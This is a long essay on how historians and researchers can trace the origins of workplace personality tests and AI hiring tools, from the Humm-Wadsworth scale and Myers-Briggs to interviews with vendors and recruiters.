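In *Temperamental Workers*, Lussier (2018) followed the scale through popular articles, trade magazines and academic journals, and found Humm and Wadsworth promoting it in all of them as a scientific way to screen out "problem employees" and find people with "normal" temperaments. She argues that the debate over whether the scale was scientific can't be separated from the debate over whether it was good for business, because its makers argued both at once. In a conference paper, *Temperament at work*, Lussier (2013) adds that the partners' credentials complemented each other, since Humm had researched the heritability of mental disorders and Wadsworth could talk to managers about efficiency. In 1939 Humm was pitching the scale in the magazine *Nation's Business* as a way to match the right person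 to the right job.

Lussier ties the scale's success to the labour conflicts of the 1930s. The Labor Relations Act of 1935 stopped managers from asking employees about union sympathies and using the answers in personnel decisions. Managers could still test for "maladjustment", and according to Lussier both psychologists and executives equated maladjusted workers with union agitators, socialists and radicals. Mongin, a historian at California State University, Long Beach, goes further and argues that managers used personality tests between 1924 and 1955 to find the least politically active workers. Mongin quotes a researcher who in 1947 defined maladjustment as including a "deviation in behavior and attitude from the accepted norms of the group", which was broad enough that it could describe a shop steward in a plant whose managers opposed unions.

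Time reported that Lockheed Aircraft, the scale's star client, credited the test with low staff turnover, few dismissals and the absence of serious labour disputes. This is a small piece of direct evidence for Lussier's point about what employers thought they were buying.

It is much weaker evidence of what the scale detected. None of the questions that Time and Lussier quote mentions a union, although "Do you think traffic policemen have the right attitude toward motorists?" might pick up feelings about authority. To show that the scale kept union members out, a historian would need something like a rejected applicant's profile with a manager's note on it, or a comparison of scores between members and non-members. The dates also count against the idea that Humm and Wadsworth designed the scale to get round the 1935 act. Lussier puts the start of its development in the early 1930s, and the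 *American Journal of Psychiatry* published their article the same year the act became law. The act explains the sales better than the design, but workers had already won a legal right to organise in 1933, so the dates don't settle the makers' motives.

Estimates of how widely the scale was used also depend on its sellers. Time reported that some 2,000,000 workers had taken it and that 225 corporations would not change their personnel without consulting it. Lussier also writes in a conference paper that over two million people took it before the war. The figures agree, but both may come from Humm's publicity, in which case they count as one source. Time reported 350,000 tests at Lockheed alone, which a researcher could check against the company's personnel records if those survive.

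### The dispute over whether it worked

Severinsen collected the evidence in the scale's favour. Some of it concerns reliability, meaning whether a test gives the same person a similar result twice. A 1939 study found an average correlation of about 0.85 between first and second results across the seven components. That is good, but a reliable test can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always adds five kilos.

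The main figure for predictive validity comes from a 1944 article in which Doncaster Humm and a co-author, also named Humm, reported a correlation of 0.72 between test results and later performance at one of their own clients. If correct, the scale would account for about half of the variation in performance ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$). By comparison, Barrick and Mount's well-known 1991 review of personality and job performance found a correlation of only about 0.2 for conscientiousness, the best general predictor among the traits it covered. Severinsen mentions a private 1974 follow-up that replicated the Humms' result, but its details are commercially confidential, so outsiders cannot check it.

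In 1997 the scale's owner asked 56 client companies how accurate its reports on their employees had been, and 91% chose "consistently accurate". These clients had paid for the reports and had presumably read them before watching the employees at work, and a manager who has read that an employee is stubborn will tend to notice stubborn behavior.

*Measures of Mental Health from the Humm-Wadsworth Temperament Scale*, a 1950 article, reports a score that separated people known to be psychotic from people known to be well adjusted "without exception". The researchers calculated it by subtracting each of the other components from the Normal score and adding up the differences. Employers rarely have to make that distinction. They need to know which of two ordinary applicants will be the better riveter, and a measure that separates psychotic from well-adjusted people perfectly can be useless for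 that.

Time magazine called one prediction Humm's most spectacular achievement. Humm tested 60 trainees at a United Airlines school and named seven who he predicted would fail, and all seven did. There are $\binom{60}{7}$, or about 386 million, ways to choose seven people out of 60, so this was not a lucky guess. The prediction was also much more accurate than a correlation of 0.72 would normally allow. Perhaps the instructors knew whom Humm expected to fail, or perhaps people exaggerated the story as they retold it.

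The best-documented check that found against the Humm-Wadsworth scale was by Isabel Briggs Myers, a housewife and former mystery novelist in Pennsylvania. In January 1942 she read a *Reader's Digest* article that recommended the scale to employers as a way to find each worker a suitable job and so raise output. According to Hoffarth, she went to work for Edward Hay, who ran personnel at a Philadelphia bank that had used the scale for years. She gave it to all the current employees, rescored the old tests, and found little or no correlation between a person's profile and success in a particular job. But she was already writing questions for a rival test, and Hoffarth takes the episode from a biography issued by the company that published that test.

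Both sides therefore had something to sell. Briggs Myers's result is easier to believe because, unlike Humm's figure, it fits what later research has found about personality tests in general. Severinsen, who had the owner's cooperation and thought well of the scale, still conceded that there was little established statistical information about it after decades of use.

### Under licence, with new names

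The scale was also used in Australia. Cummings says that Chandler Macleod gained a licence to use it in 1959, the year the firm opened. Severinsen, who does not name the company she worked with, says that its founders gained worldwide rights in the late 1950s. These are almost certainly the same firm, but a licence to use a test differs from owning it, and only the contract would settle which the firm had. It worked out new norms for Australians in 1966, 1977 and 1999. Severinsen analysed the answers of 27,245 people who had taken the test for a job application, a promotion or career advice.

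Severinsen found that nobody had made major revisions to the questions since 1935. The labels changed, however, with Hysteroid, Manic, Depressive, Autistic, Paranoid and Epileptoid becoming Hustler, Mover, Double-Checker, Artist, Politician and Engineer. The blogger at Practical Emotional Intelligence claims to have invented these names for a book on selling, after the publisher demanded something less pejorative. Each new name keeps the initial of the psychiatric term because users of the scale already talked in initials ("you are such a P").

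The same writer later noticed a problem with the theory, since psychologists were no longer sure that an "epileptic personality" exists. He decided that the illness behind the Engineer was really obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that the model still held. In any test's history, it is worth watching for supporters who, like him, keep a score but replace their reason for believing in it.

A manager who read in 2006 that a candidate was a strong Engineer could not have guessed that the category came from 1920s psychiatry. A researcher could establish this in an afternoon by comparing the thesis, the blog post and the 1935 article.

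### Myers-Briggs and other corporate tests

Briggs Myers finished the first version of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator in 1943. She based it on the theory of Jung, whose work her mother, Katharine Briggs, had studied for two decades. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books on Emre's book *The Personality Brokers*, the two women wanted to describe ordinary people in neutral or positive terms, and Briggs Myers thought that managers should look for strengths rather than sort people into normal and abnormal.

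Emre wanted to use Briggs Myers's papers, but the Florida foundation that holds them refused, she told Gross, to protect Briggs Myers's image. She worked from Katharine Briggs's papers instead, and became more sympathetic the longer she read them. The letters contain the frustrations of two ambitious women in a household, so it's not surprising that the book is largely about mothers and daughters. A historian with access to the closed papers might have written a different one. Historians of tests also need to understand statistics. Muldoon (2020), in a review also titled *The Personality Brokers*, admired the biography but complained that Emre barely discusses validity and confuses statistical significance with the consistency of a test.

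One of the harshest criticisms of the Indicator appeared in an internal memo. The Educational Testing Service, the company behind the SAT college entrance exam, took on the test in 1959 and assigned a statistician to write its manual. He wrote in the memo that one of the test's four dimensions "merely measured talkativeness" and that another only separated conservatives from liberals. A researcher who had read only the published material would have missed this.

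Hoffarth's dissertation follows the Indicator and four other tests through corporate America, partly with the archives of a personality research institute at Berkeley. He argues that after the war the sales talk moved from adjusting workers to their jobs towards helping them develop themselves, while managers kept control of how they used the results. Talks to professional audiences are some of his best evidence. In 1974 the institute's co-founder told business executives that assessment contributes to an employee's "self-development". In 1987 the creator of the California Psychological Inventory, which sorts people into four types, told psychologists that Alphas would move toward top management and Betas toward middle management. These speeches are good evidence of what the makers had in mind, but poor evidence of whether any company promoted its Alphas.

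### Descent and resemblance

Historians use "influence" for several kinds of connection, and different records support each one. A citation proves that the later author knew of the earlier work, but not that they read it or agreed with it. A shared person, such as a co-author or former employee, shows that an idea could have been passed on. A licence proves that a company acquired a particular test. Copied questions prove that some of the content came from an earlier test, even if the maker does not acknowledge it.

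A citation and a shared person link the Humm-Wadsworth scale back to Rosanoff, and a licence and the same questions link it forward to Australia. The Myers-Briggs Indicator took its commercial purpose from the scale, but not its constructs. Briggs Myers knew the scale well and got from it the idea of a "people-sorter" for employers, but she thought the scale useless and did not take her theory from it. It would therefore be wrong to trace the Indicator's constructs back to Rosanoff's psychiatric illnesses through this connection.

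Lussier also says that the scale directly inspired the creators of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire from the early 1940s that became a standard psychiatric test. To check this, a researcher could compare the two lists of questions, then search the creators' papers for any account of what they borrowed.

A researcher who has found only a resemblance between two tests still has to rule out explanations other than copying. Both tests may descend from a third. The Woodworth Personal Data Sheet, which the US Army commissioned in 1917 to identify recruits at risk of shell shock, led to a series of questionnaires about maladjustment, and two of its descendants will look alike even if neither copied the other. People may also arrive at the same idea independently, since anyone who wants to predict behaviour cheaply is likely to think of asking people about their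 habits. A missing citation doesn't prove that a test was developed independently, because vendors have no duty to cite their sources.

### Does face analysis revive physiognomy?

This standard is useful for testing a common criticism of tools that score faces and voices. Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson have called such systems "physiognomic AI", and the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa has described automated video interviewing as a new form of phrenology, which claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. They object that the software judges character and ability from the body, as physiognomists did, with the added authority of a computer.

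Employers used physiognomy. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual from the 1920s, says that an investigator may, "if disposed", try the "Blackford system", the "Merton system" or some other way of inferring abilities from the face. The wording suggests little enthusiasm for these methods. The 1927–28 volume of *Personnel Journal* has an article titled "Ability and Facial Measurements", so psychologists were investigating the question at the time. A publication list at Bowling Green State University includes an article by Michael Zickar on the rise and fall of Katherine Blackford's character analysis.

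These records show that the practice existed in hiring offices and that specialists took it seriously enough to examine it. They don't link it to any present-day vendor. Nobody has found a developer who cites Blackford, a firm that bought her system, or a facial chart that reappears in a training dataset. For most hiring products, even the link to Paul Ekman's research on facial expressions is an inference.

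A defender of the software can do more than point to the missing link. Physiognomists read character from the permanent shape of the face, whereas expression research studies movement. Charles Darwin drew this distinction in 1872, at the start of *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals*, where he set physiognomy aside as a different subject. The defender can say that if the software has any ancestors, they are in expression research. The defender can add that a vendor that trains a model on the interviews of past employees isn't applying a theory of facial features, so the model should be judged by whether it predicts performance.

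The reply works well against the claim that one practice descends from the other, but less well against the claim that both make the same kind of inference, which can be all that "revive" means. Expression research, at its most confident, infers a passing feeling from a smile. A hiring tool has to go further and infer a lasting quality, such as conscientiousness or suitability for a sales job, as physiognomists did. The software also does not keep the shape of a face separate from its movement, because a video contains both, and a model that learns from video may use whichever predicts its target. Voice recordings raise the same difficulty, since they contain both the pitch set by a person's anatomy and the way the person chooses to speak.

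A vendor could test this by giving the model a single still frame of each applicant with a neutral face and comparing the scores with those from the full video. If they were nearly the same, the model would be scoring the shape of the face, and its critics would be right to call it physiognomy, even if its developers had never heard of Blackford. HireVue's former face analysis would have been a good candidate for this test.

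### What archives leave out

Companies throw away records, and the files of rejected applicants have little value to them once the job is filled. Those files would best answer the question about union members. Failed tests from small firms are less likely to leave records than a best-seller like the Humm-Wadsworth scale. A historian who generalises from the tests that survive in archives will probably overestimate how well the typical test sold and how carefully its makers documented it.

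Surviving papers may be closed, as Briggs Myers's were, or partly closed, like the 1974 study. When owners refuse access, the public history depends on what they chose to release. A refusal is not evidence that the papers contain something damaging, since families and companies have ordinary reasons for privacy.

The published record also contains far more from the people who sold the tests than from those who took them. Humm and Wadsworth wrote for the magazines and journals in which Lussier traced them, but the two million workers mostly did not, so their side has to come from indirect sources. Lussier (2018), in *Our ongoing love-hate relationship with personality tests*, reports that union supporters called industrial psychologists "servants of power", and that complaints about privacy and discrimination reached the US Congress in the mid-1960s. William Whyte's 1956 book *The Organization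 Man* includes an appendix on cheating on personality tests, which advises readers to give the most banal answer they can. Union newspapers, grievance files and letters to members of Congress are the obvious places to look for more.

Historians also choose their questions in the present. Davidson begins his history of personality traits with Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm that collected Facebook data to profile voters, and asks what led to it. That is a fair way to choose a subject, but it can distort the history to fit the present concern. The American Prospect, a political magazine, says that the original purpose of pre-hire testing, which it dates largely to the 1930s, was to screen out union supporters. The evidence for union screening in that decade is decent. But the Army's questionnaire dates from 1917, and Mongin describes factory managers using personality tests from 1924,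 before the 1935 act that stopped them asking about unions. A historian who is worried about blacklists today can easily begin the history in 1935. Historians can guard against this by writing out the dated records in order, including those that don't fit, before deciding what the story is about.

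## Interviewing the people who build and sell hiring tools

Most of the people who designed today's hiring tools are still working, so a researcher can ask them where their ideas came from. Their answers can reveal sources that were never written down. For example, an engineer may have copied a scoring rule from a previous employer, or a founder may have heard about a trait at a lecture. Most published interviews with vendors, though, had other aims.

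### Questions that lead to a source

If a researcher asks a vendor how its tool works, the answer will probably resemble the vendor's website. Questions about particular decisions work better, especially if the researcher also asks for something in writing.

| Question | What a useful answer contains | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you choose this trait and not another? | The alternatives, and who argued for each | Design notes, early pitches to investors |
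| Which paper, test or product did it come from? | A name, and when the team first came across it | A licence, a reference list, a patent's citations |
| Who decided what a good employee is? | A person or client, and the measure they used | The form a client fills in to set up the tool |
| What did you try and drop? | The feature, the date and the reason | Test results, old versions of the product |
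| Which parts did you buy? | The supplier and the version | The contract, the supplier's manual |

The documents matter because people tend to remember their decisions as more orderly than they were. A founder who chose ten traits over a weekend may sincerely remember doing a literature review. If the founder names a paper, the researcher should find out whether the team read it before or after settling on the design, because a paper they found afterwards could only have been used to justify it.

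The wording of a question can also produce a false account of where a tool's ideas came from. Asked "Did you base this on the Big Five?", the model that describes personality with five broad traits, even someone who picked up the term from a customer last year may say yes. "What were you reading when you chose these traits?" is harder to answer, but a specific answer is better evidence of the source.

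Dropped features are a good interview topic because vendors rarely advertise them. HireVue's decision to stop analysing applicants' faces, for example, has several possible explanations. Drage and Mackereth (2022) report in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* that the decision followed an external audit. Someone who was at the meetings could say whether the auditors found a problem or the company had already decided to drop the feature.

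In *Regimes of justification in the datafied workplace*, Dencik and Stevens (2021) print the questions they prepared for vendors, including why the tool uses its particular variables, how the company arrived at its method of analysis, and who tests the tool for accuracy. In *Sociotechnical imaginaries of social inequality in the design and use of AI*, Sartori and Collett (2025) asked vendors how their systems work, what AI they contain, why clients buy them, what the design priorities were, and whether they address inequality. Neither list includes a question about which paper or earlier test a trait came from, so these studies are good evidence of how vendors talk about their products, but they show a trait's origins only if a vendor happens to mention them.

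### What confidentiality removes

To publish a lineage, a researcher has to name the people who knew a particular test and worked on a particular product. But interviewees often agree to talk only if the researcher leaves the names out. For example, *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of fairness checks on lending algorithms, lists its 35 interviewees by number and broad role, such as "engineer" or "lawyer", and also blurs details of their employers and jobs so that nobody can identify them.

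In their study of hiring, Sartori and Collett also replaced company names with labels such as "Vendor 1" or "Client 3", and they changed some job titles while keeping the type of role. They have not published the underlying data, citing anonymity and the companies' trade secrets, but will share it on reasonable request. Without the names, another researcher can't compare what Vendor 4 said in 2023 with its website or patents.

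A vendor may want a confidentiality agreement before it shows a researcher a technical report or a scoring model. The researcher then sees better evidence but may lose the right to describe it. It is worth negotiating in advance for permission to publish at least the name and date of a document, and for terms that let the vendor correct factual errors but not veto conclusions.

Researchers can use a confidential answer to find public evidence. If an engineer says in confidence that a game copies a memory test from the 1980s, the researcher can look for a patent that cites the test, then cite the patent instead of the interview. This can still expose the engineer if only three people at the company knew about the test, so the researcher should get the engineer's approval before publishing.

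### Twelve companies in Italy

Sartori and Collett wanted to compare Italy with the United States and Britain, but dropped the comparison after none of the 20 vendors they contacted in those two countries replied. Of the 48 companies they approached in Italy, 12 took part, seven of them vendors and five clients that used hiring tools. A company that both built and used its own system counted as a vendor.

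Between March and May 2023, the researchers interviewed 17 people, 11 from vendors and six from clients, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They held the interviews on Microsoft Teams, which also transcribed them, and then translated the transcripts themselves or with the translation program DeepL. This method is accurate enough for recording opinions, but automatic transcription might garble the name of an obscure test, so a researcher tracing the origins of a claim would need to check the name with the speaker.

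Five of the 11 people interviewed from vendors were chief executives. The others were a development director, a project manager, a finance director and three people, from two companies that screen CVs, who worked as both engineers and data scientists. At each of the three vendors that analyse video, the only person interviewed was the chief executive, so the interviews include no engineer's account of the products with the most disputed claims.

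The researchers looked for "sociotechnical imaginaries", Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's term for a group's shared vision of a desirable future that technology will help bring about. They found three and named each after an image that someone used in an interview.

#### The tool as a neutral judge

The chief executive of Vendor 3 said that hiring tools bring "a third eye" into a company's evaluations. In this view, recruiters are biased and have bad days, while the software uses only relevant information. One client said that the machine can't discriminate because nobody has told it to.

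The companies said they believed this because their software hides details such as name, age, gender, nationality and photograph, and because it assesses "soft skills", such as confidence, which they thought fairer than judging people by their education. At Vendor 6, applicants rate themselves from 1 to 10 on about 30 soft skills, and the software matches the ratings to what the employer wants.

Sartori and Collett reply that skills also depend on background. Removing a woman's name from her CV doesn't change which subjects she had the chance to study, and confidence may depend on schooling as much as a degree does. They also point out that people still set the criteria. Vendor 3, for example, tells its clients to pick 12 soft skills from a list.

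That remark is one of the most useful in the study for anyone tracing a claim, because it partly shows who defined a good employee. The client did, but only by choosing from the vendor's menu. The next question is who wrote the menu and what they copied it from, which the article doesn't say.

This justification is common well beyond Italy. In *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025) review 212 publications on the subject and argue that presenting AI as the cure for human bias directs attention to individual decision-makers and away from inequalities in how organisations work.

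#### The tool as a market inevitability

A client's chief executive compared technology to a river that people can steer a little but not block. Vendors said they were meeting a demand for speed and low cost, and clients said they had to keep up. Client 2 bought its tool because it handles large numbers of sales applicants quickly. When asked how the company made sure that the system did not perpetuate inequality, its chief executive said, "We have actually not honestly asked ourselves this question."

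That admission is strong evidence because it reflected badly on the speaker. It is better support than any general talk about markets for Sartori and Collett's view that inequality was a low priority for some of these companies.

The river also brought out the closest thing in the study to an origin story. The chief executive of Vendor 2, which analyses video, had been an intern at a recruitment agency and saw how much time people there wasted skimming résumés. When candidates came in for an interview, they often didn't match what was on paper. This explains why somebody wanted an alternative to the résumé, but not why they thought software could find a person's qualities in a video. A researcher interested in the claim's history would have had to ask further questions about that.

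#### The tool as an engine nobody has looked into

The chief executive of Vendor 1 complained that people look at the casing of the car but know nothing about what is under the bonnet. He seems to have meant other people, but Sartori and Collett apply the image to both vendors and clients, and they give some good examples.

Vendor 4 sells video analysis and screening. When the researchers asked its chief executive whether the system discriminated, he said that technicians, unlike him, went over the code, and that the technology was "partly developed by us, partly external". They asked what type of AI it used, and he asked what they meant. As examples, they asked whether it was machine learning and, if so, whether it was supervised (the program learns from examples that people have labelled) or unsupervised (it looks for patterns without labels). He said that it was machine learning but that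 he probably couldn't be more specific, because his data scientists understood it better. The researchers believed that he did not know and was not hiding anything.

If the system learned from labelled videos, somebody decided which of the people in them were confident or conscientious. A researcher tracing the history of the claim would want to know who made those decisions and what instructions they had. An interviewee who can't say whether the videos were labelled can't answer those questions.

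Asked about applicants with autism or a facial tic, Vendor 3's chief executive said that the system used only the transcript, so an accent or a stutter made no difference. When the researchers pressed him, he said that "in truth" the company also analysed emotion from the audio. Sartori and Collett treat this as a failure of openness, though he may have answered carelessly at first. Either way, the follow-up questions revealed that the product relies on an assumption about voices that his first answer had denied, whereas a fixed questionnaire would have recorded only the denial.

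#### How far the pictures reach

Sartori and Collett report that each image came up explicitly in at least one interview and was implied throughout the rest, but they don't count how many people held each view. They also analysed vendors and clients together, because the same themes appeared in both groups. This suits a study of attitudes to inequality, but it is less helpful for tracing claims, since a client usually knows nothing about where a vendor got the traits it uses.

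### Justifying "fit"

Dencik and Stevens interviewed executives from eight providers of hiring tools between September 2019 and June 2020, in person or by video. The interviews lasted about an hour on average. They chose providers for their prominence and reached them through existing contacts.

The executives' main argument was that employers hire people who don't fit the job, and that data can identify those who will. Dencik and Stevens note that the executives rarely said concretely what "fit" meant. Several contrasted it with the résumé. One said that their company ignored job experience because it has "a low correlation" with predictions of success. Another promised to find "unconscious patterns" in an applicant's language that reveal motivation, attitude and personality. A third spoke of "the biological building blocks of human performance".

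These answers give more clues about where the claims came from than the Italian ones do. The executive who dismissed job experience was appealing to research on what predicts performance, and a follow-up question could have identified the study. The company that analysed language also said that it measured reaction time, the ability to correct a mistake quickly, and working memory. Those terms come from laboratory psychology, so a researcher would ask which tasks the company had adapted and whether it had a licence for them.

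The executives defended automation in different ways. One said that every algorithm starts with some prejudice because people make it. Another knew of no organisation that could prove its past hiring data was free of bias. Dencik and Stevens say they did not aim to assess whether the vendors' claims are valid. They prepared a question about who tests accuracy but don't report the answers in their article.

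Drage and Mackereth studied the public materials of three vendors of video interviewing software rather than interviewing anyone. The vendors were HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, whose websites had 579, 599 and 97 pages respectively. They searched the pages and white papers for "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender" and analysed the passages they found. They identified four claims: that the tools remove bias, make a workforce more diverse, can read inner characteristics from outward appearance, and can identify a company's ideal candidate.

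They relied on sales copy but found more named sources than appear in either interview study. All three vendors mapped the Big Five onto applicants' recorded answers, and Retorio combined the Big Five with a program called FaceReader Online. A researcher can trace the Big Five through the psychological literature and FaceReader Online through its documentation. Interviewees in the other studies may have mentioned similar names, but the authors could have removed them to protect the interviewees.

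Drage and Mackereth also place these products in a longer lineage that includes Katherine Blackford's analysis of character from faces, again based on a resemblance. A developer at Retorio who had never heard of Blackford could still have got the idea from a supplier or a textbook.

### The companies that did not answer

Twelve of the 48 Italian companies agreed to take part, so the interviews provide little evidence about the other 36. Even if all 12 believed their software to be neutral, the share among all 48 could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. The article doesn't report how many of the refusals came from vendors and how many from clients.

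Sartori and Collett take the silence of the American and British vendors as a sign of how closed the industry is. They may be right, but vendors also ignore messages from strangers because they are busy. Dencik and Stevens reached executives whose tools were in use in the United States and Europe, which suggests that an introduction helps. Those executives were probably more comfortable with academics than executives at a typical vendor.

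Interviewing people at companies accused of wrongdoing takes more preparation. Teixeira and Bridge, who write about interviewing leaders of firms with histories of labour exploitation, bribery or pollution, recommend planning the whole effort as a "campaign". Some hiring vendors now face lawsuits, and their lawyers have good reason to keep employees away from researchers.

Working with a company solves much of the problem. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) draws on interviews with 40 people, including job seekers, employers, recruiters and other employees of a job portal. That is more than twice the number in the Italian study. But the paper is about what fairness should mean, which is less risky for a company to discuss than where its test came from.

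### Leaders, rehearsed answers and bought-in parts

Researchers who gain access to hiring-tool companies usually interview their leaders. Sartori and Collett defend this by arguing that leaders direct how their companies design and use the tools. That is true of the choice of market and the promises on the website. But a data scientist may have chosen the variables for reasons the chief executive never heard, such as finding them in a free dataset.

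Leaders are also practiced at telling their company's story, and a founder who has told it to investors and journalists will tell it fluently again. Researchers can read the company's website and earlier press interviews beforehand, and treat any answer that repeats them as the same source rather than a second one. They can also compare the answers with the product. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters, pairs its interviews with an analysis of what the tools they named can do, and the same combination would suit vendors. For instance, a researcher could check Vendor 3's claim about transcripts by submitting two recordings of the same words in different tones of voice. Observing developers at work is a stronger check, but access is even harder to get.

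Interviews with a vendor reveal less about components it bought from other companies. Vendor 4's technology was partly external, so its own data scientists may not know why the supplier's component treats a certain expression as a sign of stress. The problem is larger for a vendor that builds on another company's general-purpose language model, because the vendor did not choose the text the model was trained on. The supplier may also be a much bigger company and no more willing to talk.

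### From "could not say" to "there is no basis"

The interview with Vendor 4's chief executive does not establish that the product lacks a sound basis. He did not say so, and there are at least three other explanations for his answers. His data scientists may know the basis, the supplier may know it, or he may have been the wrong person to ask about types of machine learning.

How much the answer should change a researcher's mind depends on how often people in that job could explain a good product. Suppose that the researcher begins by thinking it equally likely that the tool has a sound basis and that it has none. Suppose also that 60% of chief executives with a sound tool could not explain it, compared with 80% of those with a baseless one. These figures are invented, but with them the probability that the tool is baseless, once the chief executive has failed to explain it, is:

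$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.57$$

The researcher has moved only from 50% to 57%. Now suppose that the lead data scientist can't explain it either, and that only 5% of data scientists with a sound tool would fail to, compared with 60% of those with a baseless one. Starting again from 50%, that failure alone would raise the probability that the tool is baseless to about 92%. So the researcher should ask the data scientists and the supplier for both an explanation and a validation study before drawing a conclusion.

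"Basis" can also mean either a theory or a correlation. The makers of a model that predicts performance may be unable to explain why it uses a particular trait, while the phrase "biological building blocks" offers a fluent explanation but no evidence.

The chief executive's answers support a narrower conclusion, that he was selling a claim he couldn't vouch for and that a client who relied on his explanation would have learned no more than the researchers did. He also told the researchers that the company had not trained its algorithm to deal with accents or facial tics. That is worrying, but he didn't know how the system learned, so his statement needs checking with his engineers too.

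Public criticism sometimes skips these steps. In the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue*, Drage is concerned that some vendors are selling "snake oil". The same article says the tools are often proprietary, so how they work is a mystery. Not knowing how a tool works is a good reason to be suspicious of it, but it can't show that the tool is worthless.

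Drage and Mackereth's paper has better evidence for the suspicion. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting in Munich tested Retorio's software with actors. Putting on glasses lowered a candidate's score for conscientiousness, and a headscarf lowered the score for neuroticism. The software rated another test subject as much more conscientious in front of a bookshelf or art than in front of a plain wall. Journalists at MIT Technology Review found that myInterview's assessment of an applicant's personality changed with the language of the test. These were small trials, and the Munich one did not establish that Retorio's software was biased against any racial group. But conscientiousness is supposed to be a lasting quality of the person, so a score that changes with the background is measuring something else as well.

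## Interviewing recruiters and hiring managers

Recruiters can seldom say where a hiring tool's ideas came from. They see a score or a ranked list, but not how the vendor defines the construct behind it, such as job fit. Many of the recruiters whom Simpson and colleagues interviewed for the TARAI Index could not explain how their tools reached a result. But recruiters know things that a vendor may not, such as which score counts as good enough, when someone overrules the tool, and whether anyone looks at the low scorers. They also apply their own theories about good candidates alongside the tool's.

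### From a score to a decision

Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, interviewed 26 people between June and September 2020 and based their study on the 15 who had the most experience with AI tools. Eight of these talked mainly about sourcing software and seven about assessments. Each participant picked a tool they knew well and answered questions about its AI features, what they did with its results, and how they had learned to use it. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so they are best read as a historical record.

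Li and colleagues found that how people used a tool depended on the jobs they were filling. The more people a company hired for the same role, the less of the evaluation its recruiters did themselves. A multinational that filled thousands of identical call-centre jobs was at one extreme.

One manager who hired for entry-level jobs said he set the cut-off for a scored test by looking at how many people had taken it and how their scores were spread, then choosing a threshold that still saved him time. With a cut-off like this, an applicant's chances depend partly on how many others applied that month, even though the tool's claim about the applicant is the same. New York's audit rule compares groups at the median score, so an audit that followed it would not measure the effect of a threshold the manager had set at a different score.

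Users also disagreed about what a score was for. A consultant with training in occupational psychology said that game-based tests should add to what the employer knows about a candidate and never be a hard cut-off. An analyst at a company that used pymetrics' games said that candidates in the bottom tier rarely got a review. So a busy hiring team may use a score to decide whom not to look at, even if the vendor sold it as extra information.

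Other users bypassed the tool. A recruiter of technical staff was told to put every candidate through an assessment, but strong candidates kept refusing. He used an override and asked the questions himself, and said of one such candidate that "he was the best hire I made". One good hire is weak evidence against the assessment, but the overrides create a problem for anyone who later checks the scores against job performance, because the most sought-after candidates may have no score.

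Sometimes the user knows more about a test's origin than the vendor does. The manager with the movable cut-off had run his test on paper for two years before moving it to a vendor's platform. When he marked an answer there, his mark replaced the software's, and the software learned from his marks and those of other managers. The product's standard for a good answer therefore came from whoever wrote the paper test and the people who marked it, and a researcher who interviewed only the vendor would have missed them all.

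The sample was small, and Li and colleagues had little success reaching people at large companies, where most high-volume testing takes place. Only a few participants could show them the software. Their findings about thresholds and overrides therefore come mostly from participants' descriptions of their own work.

### Searching for candidates by hand

Recruiters judge AI tools by the ways of assessing their knowledge of candidates that they had before the tools arrived. Sloane (2025), in *Boolean Clashes*, describes the most important of these, the Boolean search, in which the recruiter joins keywords with AND, OR and NOT. A search for ("data engineer" OR "data scientist") AND Python NOT intern returns exactly the profiles that meet those conditions. If the recruiter removes a word, the list changes in a way they can follow. Sloane calls this an epistemology, a way of knowing who is available.

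AI-driven search doesn't exactly follow the conditions a recruiter sets. In Sloane's example, a recruiter needs someone based in New York City for tax reasons, but the top results are people in Hoboken, New Jersey. A few hours later, the same search brings up people in the Hudson Valley. The recruiter can't find out why, or which word to change. Some recruiters try to "neutralize" or "confuse" the system by entering many different searches, saving all the results in a spreadsheet and reading through them by hand.

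*Boolean Clashes* is an opinion column and doesn't give a number of interviews, so it can't establish how common this is, but Li and colleagues' participants offer some support. One technical recruiter avoided voting on the candidates a tool suggested, because she worked from her employer's account and did not know how her votes would affect what her colleagues saw. She changed the order of the results and used her own searches to "skirt the AI functionality". Another recruiter "liked" profiles freely, as he would songs on a music service, until the tool suggested only Google employees.

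Both recruiters were acting on a theory of how the software learns, and neither could check it. These theories matter to a researcher because they affect the data. If a vendor trains its product on recruiters' votes, then votes cast to teach the system and votes withheld to avoid teaching it both become evidence about candidates.

Boolean search also has a knowledge claim behind it, which is that people who have a skill will use the recruiter's word for it. The technical recruiter complained that an AI tool had given her a "great match" who listed Python but had never focused on it. A keyword search for Python would have found the same person. Boolean search has the advantage of showing why a candidate appeared, but the recruiter can still be wrong about the candidate.

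### Scores that recruiters invent

Fernandez Cruz (2024), in *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, interviewed 42 US recruiters between October 2020 and August 2021. All of them used at least one algorithmic tool and worked in high-volume recruiting, which usually means 250 or more applications per job. The interviews covered their role, their technology and particular decisions, including a time when they had disagreed with a ranking or score from the tool.

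The recruiters used two sorts of criteria. Explicit criteria, such as a degree or two years in the technology industry, came from the job advertisement and fitted easily into the software's filters. Implicit criteria came from the recruiter's knowledge of the employer and the manager. Most recruiters said that managers gave them some implicit requirements, often in coded language. A recruiter for a wealth management firm had to "find people that would feel comfortable there" for jobs in China, Japan and Singapore, and understood that the manager wanted only Asian applicants.

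Some recruiters turned implicit criteria into data. A recruiter for an educational nonprofit scored candidates' leadership from 1 to 5, based on how selective their past roles were and how many people they had influenced. An after-school tutor got a 2, a fraternity president scored high, and the top level was for people like student body presidents and newspaper editors. He said his team read the LinkedIn profile and the job to "make our best guess". They then added the score to the candidate's file.

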